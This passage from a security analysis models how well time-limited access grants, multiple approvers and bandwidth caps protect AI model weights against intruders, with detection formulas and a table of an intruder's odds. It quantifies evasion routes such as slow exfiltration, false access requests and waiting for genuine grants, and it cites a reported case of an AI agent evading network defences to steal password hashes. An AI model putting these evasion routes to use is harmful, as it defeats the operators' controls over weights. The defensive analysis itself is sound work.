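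Brown and colleagues also give a formula for slow theft. If defenders have a chance *p* of detecting the thief each day and the copying takes *T* days, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. They applied it to a thief who hides the data in a public AI service's answers, but it applies equally to a capped connection. Suppose the cap is 1 megabit per second and the daily chance of detection is 5%. A thief has less than a 1% chance of copying the full terabyte undetected, but a 74% chance if the data is compressed 16-fold. A company that sets its cap by the size of its checkpoint files could therefore badly overestimate its protection.

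Tampering may take only one command, so once an intruder is in the session, a four-hour grant offers hardly more protection than a permanent account. The speed of AI agents at Hugging Face suggests that they could use even a very short grant. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports a case from an Argentine healthcare organization in which an AI agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the network's defenses blocked it. Seventeen minutes later, it had taken five password hashes (scrambled passwords) from the server that manages logins. A four-hour grant would give an intruder time to do that 14 times.

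### What two approvers add

Instead of waiting, the intruder can submit a false request. If each approver independently catches a bad request with probability *q*, the probability that *k* approvers all let it through is (1 − *q*)^*k*. With *q* assumed to be 60%, one approver lets through 40% of bad requests, two let through 16% and three let through 6.4%. The 60% is a guess, since there is little evidence on how well people judge their colleagues' requests.

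The bigger problem is the assumption that approvers decide independently. Two approvers on the same team read the same ticket, know the same engineer and want the same training run to recover. Suppose that they react identically half the time and decide independently otherwise. Together they then let through 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 16% = 28% of bad requests. A third approver reduces this only to 23%. Ten approvers would still let through 20%, whereas the formula that assumes independence gives 0.01%.

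*SoK* (2026), a paper on infrastructure for trade between AI agents, proves this limit in general. If each reviewer errs with probability *e*, and the correlation between any two reviewers' errors is *ρ*, adding reviewers can't guarantee an error rate below *ρ* × *e*. For the invented company, this limit is 0.5 × 40% = 20%.

Assuming that half the errors are shared isn't especially pessimistic. In *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, Ghanem et al. (2026) model audits of AI agents using a shared-failure factor of 0.46, which they derive from measurements of a panel of judges. Where the reviewers have no diversity, they assume 0.70 or 0.90. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) similarly argues that two AI code reviewers with the same blind spots miss nearly as many faults together as one would alone.

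Giving the two approvers different things to check is usually better than adding a third approver. One could look in the scheduler to see whether the run has failed, while the other phones the engineer.

Refusals should also have consequences. If an intruder can try again with a new reason and new approvers, and each attempt has a 28% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 81%. A phone call to the engineer after the first refusal would probably expose the intruder.

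Adding approvers does not help when an intruder uses a session that an engineer requested for a real reason. The approvers are right to accept the request and have nothing to catch, so *q* is zero and (1 − *q*)^*k* is 1 for any number of approvers. The same is true of a dishonest engineer who waits for a run to fail and then truthfully asks for access to fix it.

### Which inputs matter most

An intruder can combine the two methods by waiting for a genuine grant and sending a false request only if none has come within two weeks. With two approvers who think alike half the time, the chance of getting root is 45% + 55% × 28%, or about 60%. Each row of the next table changes one input and leaves the rest alone.

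| Change | Account-hours per week | Chance of a genuine grant in time | Chance of root by either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 45% | 60% |
| Grants last 1 hour | 60 | 45% | 60% |
| Three approvers | 240 | 45% | 58% |
| Each approver catches 90% of bad requests | 240 | 45% | 48% |
| 30 grants per week | 120 | 26% | 47% |
| 6 grants per week | 24 | 6% | 32% |
| Detection after 1 day | 240 | 4% | 31% |
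| Detection after 122 days | 240 | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| The laptop's owner gets 3 grants per week | 240 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

The number of grants and the time to detection matter most. The chance of a genuine grant depends only on their product, so halving the number of grants helps as much as halving the time to detection. This is a strong argument for Google's method of sending routine work through approved commands.

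Approver quality matters more once grants are rare. With 6 grants a week, most of the remaining 32% comes from false requests. If each approver also caught 90% of bad requests, the total would fall to 11%.

The length of the grant has no effect in this table because the table stops when the intruder gets root. Length matters after that if the intruder wants to copy the weights through a slow connection, and it also matters against the thief who can act only at one random moment. A company that measures its progress in account-hours will tend to shorten its grants because that is the easiest way to improve the number, even though fewer grants would do more against an intruder who waits.

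### Published models and measurements

No published study appears to have measured whether companies with time-limited privileges suffer fewer or smaller breaches. *The Data Enclave Advantage* (2025) cites past breaches, including the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, to argue for just-in-time access, but a breach at a company without the control doesn't show how much the control would have helped. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) includes numbers, such as an effectiveness of 0.60 for identity controls against insiders who misuse staff computers. These values are also informed guesses, so they can't confirm the ones used here.

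The closest real measurement comes from passwords. *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, 2010) used the password histories of more than 7,700 closed university accounts to test whether forced changes kept out someone who knew an old password. They often didn't, because people made small changes to the old one. The researchers could work out the new password for 41% of accounts with unlimited guesses, and for 17% in fewer than five guesses on average. A new random SSH key doesn't have this weakness. But the paper also quotes an older objection that does apply to certificates: expiry gives no benefit against an attacker who wants to do all the damage immediately.

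The best-known theoretical model is FlipIt, a game in which a defender and an attacker secretly take control of a system from each other and pay for every move. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues) applies it to a company with 10,000 keys. The paper assumes that an attack costs $10,000 and that each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year. All the keys together earn $40,000 a year, so the attacker needs three months to recover the cost. If the company replaces its keys slightly more often than every three months, the attack loses money and a rational attacker gives up.

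That result is encouraging for secrets whose value to a thief depends on continued access, but it doesn't carry over to model weights, because a thief who has copied them keeps the copy after the company changes every key. Bowers and colleagues also show that an attacker who learns a predictable schedule can defeat it by breaking in again just after each change. They recommend changing passwords at random intervals. Random timing wouldn't stop the intruder on the laptop, who sees each new grant arrive. *BG-FlipIn* (2025) extends the game to include insiders.

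Some of the data for a better estimate already exists. In *Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs*, Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues (2014) published nine months of logins from Los Alamos National Laboratory, covering 708 million events from 11,362 users on 22,284 computers. They studied how far an intruder could travel by stealing the credentials stored on each machine, and whether storing fewer would help. One type of credential there expired after 10 hours and another had no expiry date, but they didn't compare different lifetimes. Other researchers could, because the data includes the time of every login.

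A company can also replace most of the assumptions with its own figures. It can count each engineer's grants in its access logs, and it should pay most attention to the engineers who get the most. To estimate the time to detection, its security team can place a harmless test program on an engineer's laptop, with the engineer's consent, and count the days until someone notices it.
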